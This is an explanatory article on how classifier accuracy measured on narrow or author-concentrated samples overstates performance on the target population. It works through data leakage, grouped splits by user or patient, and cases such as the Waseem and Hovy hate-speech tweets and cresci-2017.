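# Why classifier accuracy on narrow, curated samples overstates performance on general data, and how to test for it

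## What an accuracy figure measures, and for which population

A classifier is a program that sorts items into a fixed set of classes. Social media platforms use classifiers to find hateful posts, security firms use them to find malware, and researchers use them to detect automated accounts or guess whether a user leans left or right. Developers usually build a classifier by machine learning. They collect items, have people label each one with its class, and run an algorithm that finds which features go with which label. Then they test the classifier on other labelled items and report its accuracy, the share of items on which its answer matches the label.

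Those labelled items are seldom a random sample of the material the classifier will later be used on. Labelling is slow and expensive, so developers take what is easy to get, such as posts by a few prolific users, posts about one event, people who state their politics in their profile, or equal numbers of each class. A dataset restricted like this is a narrow sample. The target population is all the posts, people or records on which the classifier has to work. For a platform's moderators, it may be the general stream, meaning everything that passes through the platform in a given period.

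Accuracy on a narrow sample is usually higher than accuracy on the target population, and even a near-perfect score on the sample doesn't guarantee good performance on the population. In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) reached 0.98 accuracy on a popular dataset of Twitter bots with a single yes/no question, but models trained on one such dataset did poorly on the others.

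### The scores, from one table of counts

Developers split their labelled data into training data, which the classifier learns from, and test data, which they hold back to score it. A random split assigns each item to one set or the other by chance. In cross-validation, the developer divides the dataset into, say, five equal parts called folds, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats until each fold has been the test set once. The cross-validated score is the average of the five scores. Cross-validation makes good use of scarce labels because every item gets a prediction from a model that did not train on it.

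Suppose a test set holds 1,000 posts, 100 of them abusive. The classifier gives each post a score between 0 and 1 and flags every post that scores 0.5 or more.

| Score | Abusive posts | Harmless posts | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 to 1 | 50 | 10 | flag |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 30 | 80 | flag |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 15 | 270 | leave |
| 0 to 0.25 | 5 | 540 | leave |
| All | 100 | 900 | |

The totals on either side of the threshold match a worked example in *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026); the division into bands was added for illustration. Abusive posts are the positives, and their share of the data, 0.10, is the prevalence or base rate. The classifier flags 80 abusive posts (true positives) and misses 20 (false negatives). It also flags 90 harmless posts (false positives) and correctly leaves 810 unflagged (true negatives).

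| Measure | Definition | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all decisions that are right | (80 + 810) / 1,000 | 0.890 |
| True-positive rate (recall) | share of actual positives that the classifier flags | 80 / 100 | 0.800 |
| False-positive rate | share of actual negatives that the classifier flags | 90 / 900 | 0.100 |
| Precision | share of flagged cases that are actual positives | 80 / 170 | 0.471 |
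| F1 score | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 160 / (160 + 90 + 20) | 0.593 |
| Macro-F1 | mean of the F1 scores of the two classes | (0.593 + 0.936) / 2 | 0.765 |
| Balanced accuracy | mean of the true-positive and true-negative rates | (0.800 + 0.900) / 2 | 0.850 |
| AUROC | probability that a random positive scores above a random negative | 81,725 / 90,000 | 0.908 |
| Average precision | area under the precision–recall curve | see below | 0.594 |

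AUROC and average precision depend on the scores, so they cannot be calculated from the four totals alone. AUROC is the share of the 90,000 possible pairs of one abusive and one harmless post in which the abusive post scores higher, with a tie counted as half. Each of the 50 abusive posts in the top band outscores 890 harmless posts and ties with 10, which counts as 895 pairs. Summing over all the abusive posts in the four bands gives 81,725 pairs, an AUROC of 0.908. Average precision is calculated by lowering the threshold one band at a time. Recall rises from 0.50 to 0.80, 0.95 and 1, while precision falls from 0.833 to 0.471, 0.209 and 0.100. Weighting each precision by the recall gained at that step gives 0.594. Random scoring gives an average precision of about the prevalence, here 0.10, and an AUROC and balanced accuracy of about 0.5.

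The same thousand decisions yield figures from 0.47 to 0.91. Accuracy needs the most care, because a rule that never flags anything has an accuracy of 0.900 on this table, higher than the classifier's, but a balanced accuracy of only 0.5. Accuracy, precision, F1 and average precision also change when only the prevalence changes. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, ran one detector on three pools of candidates and got a precision of 1.00, 0.91 and 0.18. The true-positive rate, false-positive rate, balanced accuracy and AUROC don't change with prevalence, provided the cases within each class stay the same.

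### When a test score carries over

A developer who reports an accuracy of 0.89 is predicting performance on cases nobody has labelled yet. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) defines the quantity to predict as the average loss over the distribution of cases at deployment, which a test estimates only if the held-out cases reasonably represent draws from that distribution. If the test cases are a random sample of the target population, 1,000 of them are enough to estimate an accuracy of 0.89 to within about two percentage points either way. Otherwise, a larger test set from the same source only gives a more precise estimate of accuracy on the wrong population.

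A piece of bookkeeping shows where the wrong number comes from. Divide the cases into subgroups that do not overlap, by topic, user, source, difficulty or anything else. Overall accuracy is then the sum, over subgroups, of each subgroup's share of the cases times the accuracy within it:

$$A = \sum_g w_g\, a_g$$

This holds exactly, for any classifier and any division into subgroups. With the two classes as subgroups, the table above gives 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.89. If the labels are right, accuracy on a narrow sample can therefore differ from accuracy on the target population only if the shares $w_g$ or the within-subgroup accuracies $a_g$ differ.

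Take an invented hate-speech classifier whose developers gathered most of their posts during a football tournament.

| Posts about | Share of narrow sample | Share of target population | Accuracy in narrow sample | Accuracy in target population, if the classifier used a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Politics | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Everything else | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

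On the narrow sample, the classifier's accuracy is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.65, or about 0.913. If accuracy within each topic stays the same and only the topic shares change to match the target population, overall accuracy drops to 0.755, because a smaller share of the posts are of the kind it classifies best.

Now suppose most of the abusive football posts in the sample came from supporters of one club, who all used the same hashtag, and the classifier learned to treat the hashtag as a sign of abuse. The hashtag is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in one dataset only because of how that dataset was collected. It is rare in football posts in general, so accuracy on them falls to 0.70 and overall accuracy falls to 0.705.

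How much of the 21-point loss is attributed to the shortcut depends on the order of the calculation. The shortcut accounts for 5 points if the subgroup shares are changed first, but 20 if the subgroup accuracies are changed first. Starting with the shares is more useful, because a developer who knows the topic mix of the target population can do that step with the narrow sample's own figures and predict an accuracy of 0.755. If the classifier then scores 0.705 on real posts, its accuracy within at least one subgroup has also changed. The developer can't make this prediction if the sample has no posts from some subgroup, because there is no accuracy to reweight for it.

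In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) trained and tested a simple linear classifier to detect Android malware, using 10,000 harmless apps from the Google Play store and 1,000 malicious apps from two Chinese app markets. They then repeated the experiment with malicious apps that also came from Google Play. Recall fell from 0.964 to 0.846 with one published set of features and from 0.883 to 0.734 with another. The Google Play store's web address was among the five features that most strongly marked an app as harmless, so the classifier had partly learned to recognise the store. Accuracy with the first set of features fell only from 0.994 to 0.980, because only one app in eleven was malicious, so a twelve-point drop in recall lowers accuracy by about one point.

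### Why cross-validation misses the mismatch

Cross-validating the football classifier would expose neither fault. Random assignment gives each fold roughly 80 per cent football posts, and each fold contains the telltale hashtag. The classifier therefore scores close to 0.91 every time, and the agreement between folds looks like solid evidence. With 1,000 posts, the usual 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.89 to 0.93, well above 0.705. Other ways of splitting the folds at random would not help, because the calculation uses only the sample, and the same sample is compatible with many target populations, including some on which the classifier performs very badly. As Baygin and colleagues put it in their validation guide, repetition reduces the variation around an invalid target.

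Some mismatches are detectable within a dataset, if it records the right variable. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, took 14 datasets with genuine timestamps and compared random folds with tests in which the model trained on earlier records and predicted later ones, keeping the training sets the same size. Random folds gave an AUROC 0.023 higher on average, but the gap was positive in only 57 per cent of the datasets. It was largest where patterns drift over time, as in credit card fraud. On 92 currency-price datasets, where Roth expected no usable pattern in time, the difference was −0.006. Roth could measure the gap only because each dataset had a column of dates, and a sample that covers a single event or a single kind of user has no comparable column to split on.

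### A random post or a random user

Defining a target population also requires choosing a unit, such as posts or users. Accuracy on a random post weights users by how much they post, whereas accuracy on a random post from a random user weights them equally. Developers often make claims about per-user accuracy when they have only measured accuracy per post.

If 20 users each write 400 posts and 1,000 users each write two, the 20 heavy users account for 80 per cent of the 10,000 posts. A classifier that is right on 95 per cent of the heavy users' posts and 70 per cent of everyone else's has an accuracy of 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.90 averaged over posts. Averaged over users, its accuracy is 0.705, because heavy users are only 20 of the 1,020 users. In general, the post average exceeds the user average by the covariance between a user's number of posts and the accuracy on that user, divided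 by the mean number of posts per user. The two averages are equal when accuracy is uncorrelated with the number of posts.

Which figure matters depends on the job. A moderation team that wants to know how many wrong flags will enter its queue needs the post figure. A political scientist estimating the share of users who lean left, or a platform that suspends accounts, needs the user figure.

The choice of unit also changes how much evidence a test set provides, because posts by one person resemble each other. Baygin and colleagues' validation guide estimates the equivalent number of independent records by dividing the number of records by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of records per person and ρ is the correlation within a person. In their example, 600 stretches of brain recording from 30 people, 20 each, with a correlation of 0.6, carry about as much information as 48 independent records.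 The 8,000 posts by the 20 heavy users above are likewise weak evidence about users in general.

### How the problem got its names

Arp and colleagues checked 30 papers, published over a decade at the four leading security conferences, for ten pitfalls. One was sampling bias, where the data do not sufficiently represent the true distribution of the problem. It was at least partly present in 90 per cent of the papers, more than any other pitfall. The papers discussed only 22 per cent of all the pitfalls found in them. Arp and colleagues hand-picked the papers as representative examples, so the 90 per cent figure is not an estimate for the whole field. However, they also surveyed the researchers who wrote the papers, and 69 per cent of the 49 who replied agreed that sampling bias is frequent in security research.

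*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025), which Arp co-authored, repeated the exercise for 72 papers on large language models and security from 2023 and 2024. Every paper had at least one of nine pitfalls. Sampling bias is not a separate category among the nine, so there is no newer figure to compare with the 90 per cent.

Outside security, the usual word became leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define it as a spurious relationship between the features and the outcome that arises from the way researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. They distinguish eight types in three groups:

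- The training and test data are not cleanly separate. There may be no test set at all, or the researchers prepared both parts together, chose features using both, or left duplicates in both.
- The model uses a feature it should not have, such as a patient's blood-pressure drugs to predict high blood pressure.
- The test set does not come from the distribution of scientific interest. It may contain data older than the training data, or the same people as the training data, or it may be a biased selection.

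Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews from 17 fields that found leakage in a total of 294 papers. They regard that as a lower bound. By May 2024, their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 reviews from 30 fields, covering 648 affected papers.

Kapoor and Narayanan count a biased test set as leakage, which earlier writers had not done, and the extension is open to question. Ordinarily, leakage means that information from the test data has reached the training, and a clean split fixes it. A test set can be biased without any such transfer, so a clean split doesn't remove the bias. Kapoor and Narayanan justify the broader term on the grounds that both problems arise from a spurious correlation and inflate the score. Their definition is useful because it makes the fault depend on what the developers claim. A classifier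 tested on football posts has no such problem if its developers claim only that it works on football posts.

Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, ran 600 paired comparisons on eight datasets to measure how much leakage inflates scores. Computing category averages from the test labels raised AUROC by 2.42 points out of 100, choosing features on the full dataset by 1.93, and copying test cases into the training data by 1.52. Rescaling the data before the split had almost no effect. Roth, with 2,047 datasets, found that picking the best of several models by its test score added about 4 points. These experiments split a single dataset at random, so the training and test cases come from the same population, and the figures leave out any further overstatement caused by a mismatch with the target population. Measuring that requires labelled cases from outside the narrow sample.

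## When a few very active users supply most of the examples

A dataset with thousands of posts may be the work of very few people. *Hateful Messages* (2023), a dataset of adolescents' conversations in one Discord chat room, covers 249 registered users, and 30 of them wrote 90 per cent of the messages. Such an imbalance inflates a test score when one person, or a handful, writes most of the posts in a single class. It happens in four steps:

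1. One user writes most of the abusive posts in the sample.
2. The algorithm looks for features that separate abusive posts from harmless ones. That user's pet words, spellings, hashtags and subjects separate them very well, whether or not they have anything to do with abuse.
3. A random split puts some of the user's posts in the training data and the rest in the test data.
4. On the test data, the classifier picks up the same habits and flags the posts. Each flag counts as a correct detection of abuse, although the classifier has only recognised a writer.

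A classifier can use a writer's habits as a shortcut, like the football hashtag in the last section. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) calls this problem author bias and notes that it can affect a classifier that never sees usernames, because style and subject matter identify the author.

*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the mechanism with a single feature. Suppose a program diagnoses Parkinson's disease from walking speed, using ten recordings from each of four people. The two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and the two patients at 0.6 and 0.2. If one recording is held out, the program has nine others from the same person at exactly the same speed, so it is right every time. If all of a person's recordings are held out, Saeb and colleagues put accuracy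 at about 50 per cent. A rule that copies the diagnosis of the other person with the closest walking speed gets all four people wrong.

### The Waseem and Hovy tweets

The best-known case is Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy's 2016 hate-speech dataset, which many later researchers used to train and test their classifiers. *Author Profiling for Hate Speech Detection* (2019) reports that Waseem and Hovy searched Twitter for slurs and for terms common in hateful tweets, collected about 136,000 tweets over two months, and labelled 16,914 of them as racist, sexist or neither. They released the labels with tweet identifiers but no text, so anyone using the dataset had to download the tweets again and could not recover those that had since disappeared.

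Wiegand and colleagues counted the tweets per author in their copy of the dataset. One account wrote 1,915 racist tweets, 99 per cent of the racist class. Two others wrote 1,320 and 948 sexist tweets, together more than 70 per cent of the sexist class. Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019) report a seemingly different figure in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, where two users wrote 65 per cent of the hateful tweets.

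The papers measure different things. Wiegand and colleagues' 70 per cent is the share of sexist tweets from the two most prolific sexist authors. Arango and colleagues add the tweets of the most prolific racist author to those of the most prolific sexist author, and divide by the total number of racist and sexist tweets. The same calculation with Wiegand and colleagues' counts, and the class totals from *Author Profiling for Hate Speech Detection*, gives (1,915 + 1,320) / 5,087, or 64 per cent, so the two papers agree apart from small differences, which arose because the dataset shrank. An earlier download, in *Examining a hate speech corpus for hate speech detection and popularity prediction* (2018), had slightly more tweets from the same kind of prolific authors. Chaudhry and Lease's *You Are What You Tweet* (2020) could recover only two thirds of the tweets that Arango and colleagues had.

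| Copy of the dataset | Tweets | Racist | Sexist | From the top racist author | From the top sexist authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Examining a hate speech corpus* | – | – | – | 1,927 | 1,320 and 964 |
| *Author Profiling for Hate Speech Detection* | 16,202 | 1,939 | 3,148 | – | – |
| Wiegand and colleagues | 16,165 | – | – | 1,915 | 1,320 and 948 |
| Arango and colleagues | 14,949 | 1,851 | 2,988 | 96% of the class | 44% of the class (top author only) |
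| Chaudhry and Lease | 10,103 | 6 | 2,777 | – | – |

The last row shows how far the racist class depended on one person. Once that account's tweets were gone, six racist tweets were left.

Arango and colleagues describe a trivial classifier that uses only two usernames. It labels every tweet by the most prolific racist user as racist, every tweet by the most prolific sexist user as sexist, and all other tweets as harmless. They report an F1 score of 87 per cent. Calculated from the shares in the table, its accuracy is 0.88 and its macro-F1 is about 0.84, which is still high for a classifier that ignores the text of the tweets.

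### What became of an F1 score of 0.93

Badjatiya and colleagues in 2017 and Agrawal and Awekar in 2018 reported F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.94 on this dataset using neural networks. Arango and colleagues reran both methods with the original code and got nearly the same scores. They then corrected the methods and retested them in stages. One test used 9,000 tweets from a 2019 SemEval competition on detecting hatred of immigrants and women.

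| Training and test data | Macro-F1, Badjatiya | Macro-F1, Agrawal | Balanced accuracy, Badjatiya | Balanced accuracy, Agrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy, random split, original code | 0.931 | 0.945 | – | – |
| Same, with two errors corrected | 0.731 | 0.796 | – | – |
| Trained on Waseem and Hovy, tested on SemEval | 0.475 | 0.472 | 0.542 | 0.533 |
| Waseem and Hovy, test users unseen in training | 0.439 | 0.349 | 0.544 | 0.508 |
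| Capped and enlarged dataset, test users unseen | 0.784 | 0.758 | 0.769 | 0.767 |
| Trained on capped and enlarged dataset, tested on SemEval | 0.516 | 0.541 | 0.534 | 0.599 |

The first two rows have three classes and the others have two, hateful or not.

Both errors leaked test data into training, regardless of who wrote the tweets. Badjatiya and colleagues had learned their word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, from all the labelled tweets, including the ones they later tested on. Agrawal and Awekar had tripled the hateful tweets to balance the classes before splitting the data into training and test sets. Arango and colleagues calculate that with a 15 per cent test set, a hateful tweet has a 38 per cent chance of having copies in both sets (3 × 0.15 × 0.85). The leak is worse than that figure suggests, because a hateful tweet in the test set has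 no copy in the training data only if its other two copies also landed in the test set, which has a probability of 0.15², or about 2 per cent. A program that only looked for duplicates would therefore find about 98 per cent of the hateful test tweets.

Correcting these errors brought both methods below 0.80, and below the rule based on two usernames. The corrected scores still came from random splits, so the same users had tweets in both the training and test sets. To remove that advantage, Arango and colleagues divided the dataset by user in three different ways, so that no user had tweets in both parts, and averaged the results. Macro-F1 fell to 0.439 and 0.349. Agrawal and Awekar's method found 3.5 per cent of the hateful tweets and scored hardly better than a classifier that never flags anything, which would have averaged about 0.32 on the same three divisions.

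Part of the drop has causes other than the loss of author recognition. In one of the three divisions, all 4,099 hateful training tweets came from at most four users, and a classifier trained on so little variety can be expected to do badly on everyone else. In another, the user with the most sexist tweets wrote about 1,315 of the 1,335 hateful test tweets, so the score for that class describes performance on one person. So few users wrote the hateful tweets in this dataset that no division by user can give a good estimate of performance on new users.

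Chaudhry and Lease made a cleaner comparison by changing only the split, using the corrected version of Badjatiya and colleagues' method and the tweets that were still available. Macro-F1 was 0.803 when they split by tweet and 0.611 when they split by user, and recall on sexist tweets fell from 0.656 to 0.332. On another Twitter dataset, published by Davidson and colleagues in 2017, the same change barely affected macro-F1 (0.699 by tweet and 0.688 by user). In the copy of Davidson's data that they recovered, 566 users had written the 1,118 hateful tweets, about two each, so a classifier could gain little from recognising any one author.

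### The same comparison in health data

Medical researchers have run this comparison more often than anyone, because a single patient typically supplies dozens of recordings. Record-wise splits assign recordings to the training or test set at random, while subject-wise splits keep all of a person's recordings in the same set. Saeb and colleagues used phone-sensor data from 30 people to tell six activities apart, such as walking and sitting. In *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024) used EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They reused two published neural networks unchanged, one to diagnose Alzheimer's disease and one to detect epileptic seizures.

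Two studies from late 2026 found gaps just as large. Aggul (2026), in *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning*, cut EEG recordings into two-second windows and trained one kind of classifier to detect attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in children and Parkinson's disease in adults. Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, detected Parkinson's disease from 195 voice recordings, six or seven per person.

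| Study | Task | People | Measure | Split by recording | Split by person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeb and colleagues | Activity from phone sensors | 30 | Accuracy | 0.98 | about 0.93 |
| Brookshire and colleagues | Alzheimer's disease from EEG | 98 | Accuracy | 0.998 | 0.530 |
| Brookshire and colleagues | Seizures from EEG | 14 | Accuracy | 0.791 | 0.651 |
| Aggul | ADHD from EEG | 121 | Balanced accuracy | 0.956 | 0.610 |
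| Aggul | Parkinson's disease from EEG | 149 | Balanced accuracy | 0.920 | 0.562 |
| Datta and Miranda Soberanis | Parkinson's disease from voice | 32 | AUROC | 0.892 | 0.693 |

The size of the gap depends largely on whether the label is constant within a person. A patient with Alzheimer's disease has it in every recording, so a classifier can get the label right by recognising the patient, and the apparent accuracy of 0.998 was almost useless as a guide to accuracy on new patients. A patient with epilepsy has recordings both with and without seizures, so identity alone does not reveal the label, and Brookshire and colleagues found a smaller gap. The Waseem and Hovy hate speech dataset resembles the Alzheimer's case, because its prolific authors wrote mostly in one class.

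The gap between a random split and a split by person also depends on the number of people. In Saeb and colleagues' phone data, the error under a split by person fell from 27 per cent with two people to about 7 per cent with 30, while the error under a random split stayed near 2 per cent. In their simulations the gap also narrowed as they added people, since a larger group is harder to tell apart by the same ten features. Aggul's gaps of about 35 points probably also come partly from duplication, because neighbouring windows overlapped by half, so a random split put parts of the same two seconds of signal in both the training and test sets.

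Some models rely more than others on identifying individual people. *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG* compares six families of model on data from 121 children. When the data were split by person, the models built on hand-designed features lost more than 24 points of accuracy, while a compact neural network kept 72.7 per cent.

Many studies have split their data by recording rather than by person. Of the 62 papers that Saeb and colleagues reviewed, 28 did so, and their median error was 5.6 per cent, against 13 per cent for papers that split by person. Brookshire and colleagues reviewed 63 EEG papers and found only 17 that clearly kept each person's data on one side of the split. *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning* (2025) compared five cross-validation schemes over more than 100,000 trained models and also found strong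 differences between splits by sample and splits by person. In text classification, *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026) reports that studies of mental health on social media still do not consistently separate authors between training and test data.

### Counting the users who matter

Before training, a developer can rank users by number of posts within each class and calculate the share written by the top one, two and ten. Separating the classes is important because concentration can differ between them. In the Discord chat room, 30 users wrote 90 per cent of all messages, but 85 users wrote 90 per cent of the hateful ones. The Waseem and Hovy dataset looks less concentrated when the classes are combined, since Arango and colleagues' copy had 1,590 users.

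A single number summarises the whole distribution. If user $i$ wrote a share $s_i$ of the posts in a class, the effective number of users is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

The effective number of users is 10 if ten users each write a tenth of the posts, and 1 if one user writes them all. For the sexist tweets, Wiegand and colleagues' author counts and a class total of 3,148 give squared shares of 0.176 and 0.091 for the two main users and almost nothing for the rest. The effective number is therefore 3.7, although 491 users wrote at least one sexist tweet in Arango and colleagues' copy of the data. It is barely above 1 for the racist tweets and about 4 for all the hateful tweets together.

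The effective number also determines how much a test set can reveal. The last section gave a formula for the number of independent records that a dataset is worth when everyone contributes equally. With unequal contributions, $n$ posts are worth

$$\frac{1}{(1-\rho)/n + \rho \sum_i s_i^2}$$

independent ones, where $\rho$ is the correlation, within a user, between the classifier's results on different posts. Even with a weak correlation of 0.1, the 3,148 sexist tweets are worth about 37 independent tweets. If $\rho$ is 1, they are worth exactly the effective number of users, 3.7.

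These calculations need author information, which many published datasets leave out. Arango and colleagues asked the SemEval organisers which tweets shared an author. The organisers declined, citing privacy law and their view that hate-speech detection should focus on language, not users. Anonymous counts of tweets per author in each class would be enough for both calculations, but not for the split described next.

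### Splitting by user

A grouped split keeps every user wholly in the training data or wholly in the test data. For cross-validation with $k$ folds, the procedure is:

1. List the distinct users and shuffle the list.
2. Deal the users into $k$ folds, keeping the number of posts and the class mix as even as possible.
3. Put all of a user's posts into that user's fold.
4. For each fold in turn, fit everything on the other folds, including word embeddings, feature selection and any copying of rare cases, and then score the fold left out.
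5. Check that no identifier occurs on both sides.
6. Repeat the whole test with a random split and compare the two scores.

The last step measures how much the classifier gains when the same users appear in both the training and test data. A small difference, as on Davidson's tweets, means that recognizing authors contributes little. A large difference is a warning that accuracy may drop on new users, even if the developer cannot tell which of the users' habits the classifier has learned.

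Grouped splits are worth repeating with different random assignments, because the result of a single split may depend heavily on which folds contain the two or three most active users. Datta and Miranda Soberanis found that GroupKFold, a function in the widely used Python machine learning library scikit-learn, assigns people to folds by how much data they contributed, so shuffling the rows first doesn't change the assignment. When they shuffled the voice data ten times, GroupKFold gave the same assignment each time, while StratifiedGroupKFold with its shuffle option on gave ten different ones.

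They reported AUROC both as an average over the folds, which is unstable when a fold contains only one or two healthy people, and as a single score computed from the pooled predictions of all the folds.

### Limiting each user's share

Wiegand and colleagues suggest capping the number of posts per user, and Arango and colleagues tried it. They kept at most 250 tweets per user per class from the Waseem and Hovy dataset, which left 1,490 hateful tweets. Three users still wrote about half of these, so the effective number of users was at most about 12. They then added the hateful tweets from Davidson's dataset, under the same cap, and ended up with 7,006 tweets, 2,920 of them hateful.

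Both methods had a higher F1 on SemEval's hateful class after training on this dataset, with half as many examples as before. F1 rose from 0.211 to 0.528 for Badjatiya and colleagues' method, and from 0.216 to 0.623 for Agrawal and Awekar's. Arango and colleagues take this as evidence that the distribution of users matters, but F1 overstates the gain. Hateful tweets make up 42 per cent of the SemEval data, so a rule that flags every tweet gets an F1 of 0.59 on that class. Balanced accuracy, which doesn't reward indiscriminate flagging, fell from 0.542 to 0.534 for the first method and rose from 0.533 to 0.599 for the second, so only the second became better at telling hateful tweets from harmless ones. Even that improvement may not be due to the cap, because the Davidson tweets also brought new authors, vocabulary and subjects.

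A cap on posts per user is still useful in training, where it stops one person's habits from dominating. In a test set, however, it shifts the score from accuracy on a random post towards accuracy on a post from a random user.

### Confidence intervals over users

A standard confidence interval treats each post as independent evidence, so it is far too narrow when a few users wrote most of the posts. To correct this, the developer resamples users by drawing them at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original dataset, includes all the posts of each user drawn (twice if the user is drawn twice), and recomputes the score. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the scores form the interval.

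Aggul did this 2,000 times for the best ADHD classifier, a neural network tested only on children it had not seen. Its balanced accuracy was 0.734, with an interval from 0.656 to 0.804. If all 15,014 windows had been independent, the interval would have been only about 0.007 either way. Datta and Miranda Soberanis resampled the 32 people in the voice data and found an AUROC difference of 0.200 between the two splits, with an interval from 0.087 to 0.330.

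Baygin and colleagues recommend reporting the spread across people as well. In a simulated EEG example with 30 people, accuracy was 97 per cent under a random split. When each person was held out in turn, it averaged 71 per cent but ranged from 50 to 95 per cent across individuals. A reader who saw only the average could wrongly expect similar accuracy on every new person.

No resampling method can make up for a class having only one or two main authors. Resampled datasets contain only authors already in the sample, so the interval provides very little information about performance on other authors.

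### What a split by user leaves in

The users in a grouped test are new to the classifier, but their posts come from the same collection as the training data. The posts were found with the same search terms, labelled by the same people, and written in the same period about the same subjects. The methods scored 0.784 and 0.758 on unseen users in Arango and colleagues' capped and enlarged dataset, but 0.516 and 0.541 on SemEval. Author recognition cannot explain that drop of 22 to 27 points. The drop probably comes partly from a different definition of hatefulness, since the SemEval organisers were looking for hatred of two particular groups, and partly from topic words that the collection method had tied to one class.

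Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017), in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*, give the example of a medical study in which all the healthy participants are younger than the patients. A classifier can then diagnose the disease from signs of age, and will do just as well on people it has never seen. They worry that splitting the data by person could make everyone believe such a result is sound.

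*Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG* (2026) examines KaraOne, a public dataset in which 14 participants imagined speaking either whole words or single speech sounds. A classifier could tell from the EEG which type of prompt a participant had received, with a score of 0.84, and it could do so for all 14. A classifier can therefore separate classes that contain different proportions of words without detecting anything about the sounds. When the researchers kept only the single sounds, one apparent imagined-speech effect fell from 0.029 above chance to 0.002 below it. Holding out participants would not have exposed the problem, because the difference between words and sounds was present in all of them.

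On social media, a split by account can also fail to separate users, because one person may have several accounts. Chaudhry and Lease note that people whose accounts are suspended often open new ones, so the split may put a person's old account in the training set and the new one in the test set.

### When recognising the author is legitimate

Chaudhry and Lease argue that people who write hate speech are often repeat offenders and that platforms hold their histories, so a detector may as well use them. They gave the classifier each author's 20 most recent tweets along with the tweet to be classified. On the Waseem and Hovy tweets, macro-F1 rose from 0.803 to 0.876 when they split the data by tweet, but only from 0.611 to 0.636 when they split it by user. The history therefore helped most when the classifier had also trained on labelled tweets by the same person. On Davidson's tweets it made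 no difference. They acknowledge that the 20 tweets should come from before the tweet being classified, whereas they used the latest ones at the time of collection.

Max Little, who had reviewed Saeb and colleagues' paper, challenged splitting the data by person. If each person's data form their own cluster, holding out a person makes the test data differ in distribution from the training data. The classifier may then do badly because part of the pattern is missing from the training data, not because it had relied on recognizing individuals. He advised running both kinds of split and, where they disagree, finding the confounding feature and removing it. Saeb and colleagues replied that a diagnostic tool has to work on new patients, and that they would bet against start-ups built on results from splitting by record.

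The disagreement is largely about whose data the classifier will be used on. Little assumes that future data will come from the same mixture of people, and for those people a random split is a fair test. Saeb and colleagues are concerned with new patients at a clinic. Little is right that a classifier trained without a person's data may underfit, but in the clinic it will have no training data from any new patient.

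A random split is the wrong test even for known users, because it lets the classifier train on a user's later posts and predict the earlier ones. Gaël Varoquaux (the other reviewer) and Saeb and colleagues agree that tests on known people should hold out their future records. A platform that will see both known and new users needs two accuracy figures, one from splitting known users' posts by time and one from splitting the data by user. The overall accuracy is the average of the two, weighted by each group's expected share of posts, as in the last section's calculation for topics.

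## When the sample comes from one event or one way of collecting

To find examples of one class, developers search for a keyword or hashtag, collect posts about one news event, or set up a trap account and wait for spammers to contact it. They often gather the other class in a different way. The examples collected by one method all share the trait it required, such as a hashtag, and a classifier can use that trait as a shortcut to tell the classes apart. Putting different users in the training and test sets does not remove this shortcut.

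The Twitter dataset cresci-2017 is an extreme case. Stefano Cresci and colleagues released it in 2017 for research on bots, or automated accounts, and it contains 3,474 human accounts and 10,894 bots. Hays and colleagues reached 0.98 accuracy on it with a decision tree, a model that sorts items using a sequence of yes/no questions. Their tree used only one question, whether an account had tweeted the word "earthquake", and classified the accounts that had as human. Calling every account a bot would have scored 0.76. The human accounts came from a disaster-monitoring project in which a program replied to people who tweeted about an earthquake and asked them for details. Anyone who answered sensibly was clearly human, so the project supplied many confirmed humans who had all tweeted the same word.

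Suppose a share $h$ of the humans and a share $b$ of the bots have some trait. A rule that labels accounts with the trait as human is right about $h$ of the humans and $1-b$ of the bots, so its balanced accuracy is

$$\frac{h + (1-b)}{2} = 0.5 + \frac{h-b}{2}$$

The best one-question tree on cresci-2017 has a balanced accuracy of 0.97, so $h-b$ is 0.94. Few people on Twitter have tweeted about earthquakes, so among accounts in general $h-b$ is close to zero and the same rule does little better than chance.

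Trap accounts leave a different trait in the sample. Those used for caverlee-2011 ran for about eight months from December 2009, and very few of the spammers they caught had opened their accounts more than a month before the collection began. A decision tree with only two questions, one about the account's creation date, reaches 0.91 accuracy on this dataset.

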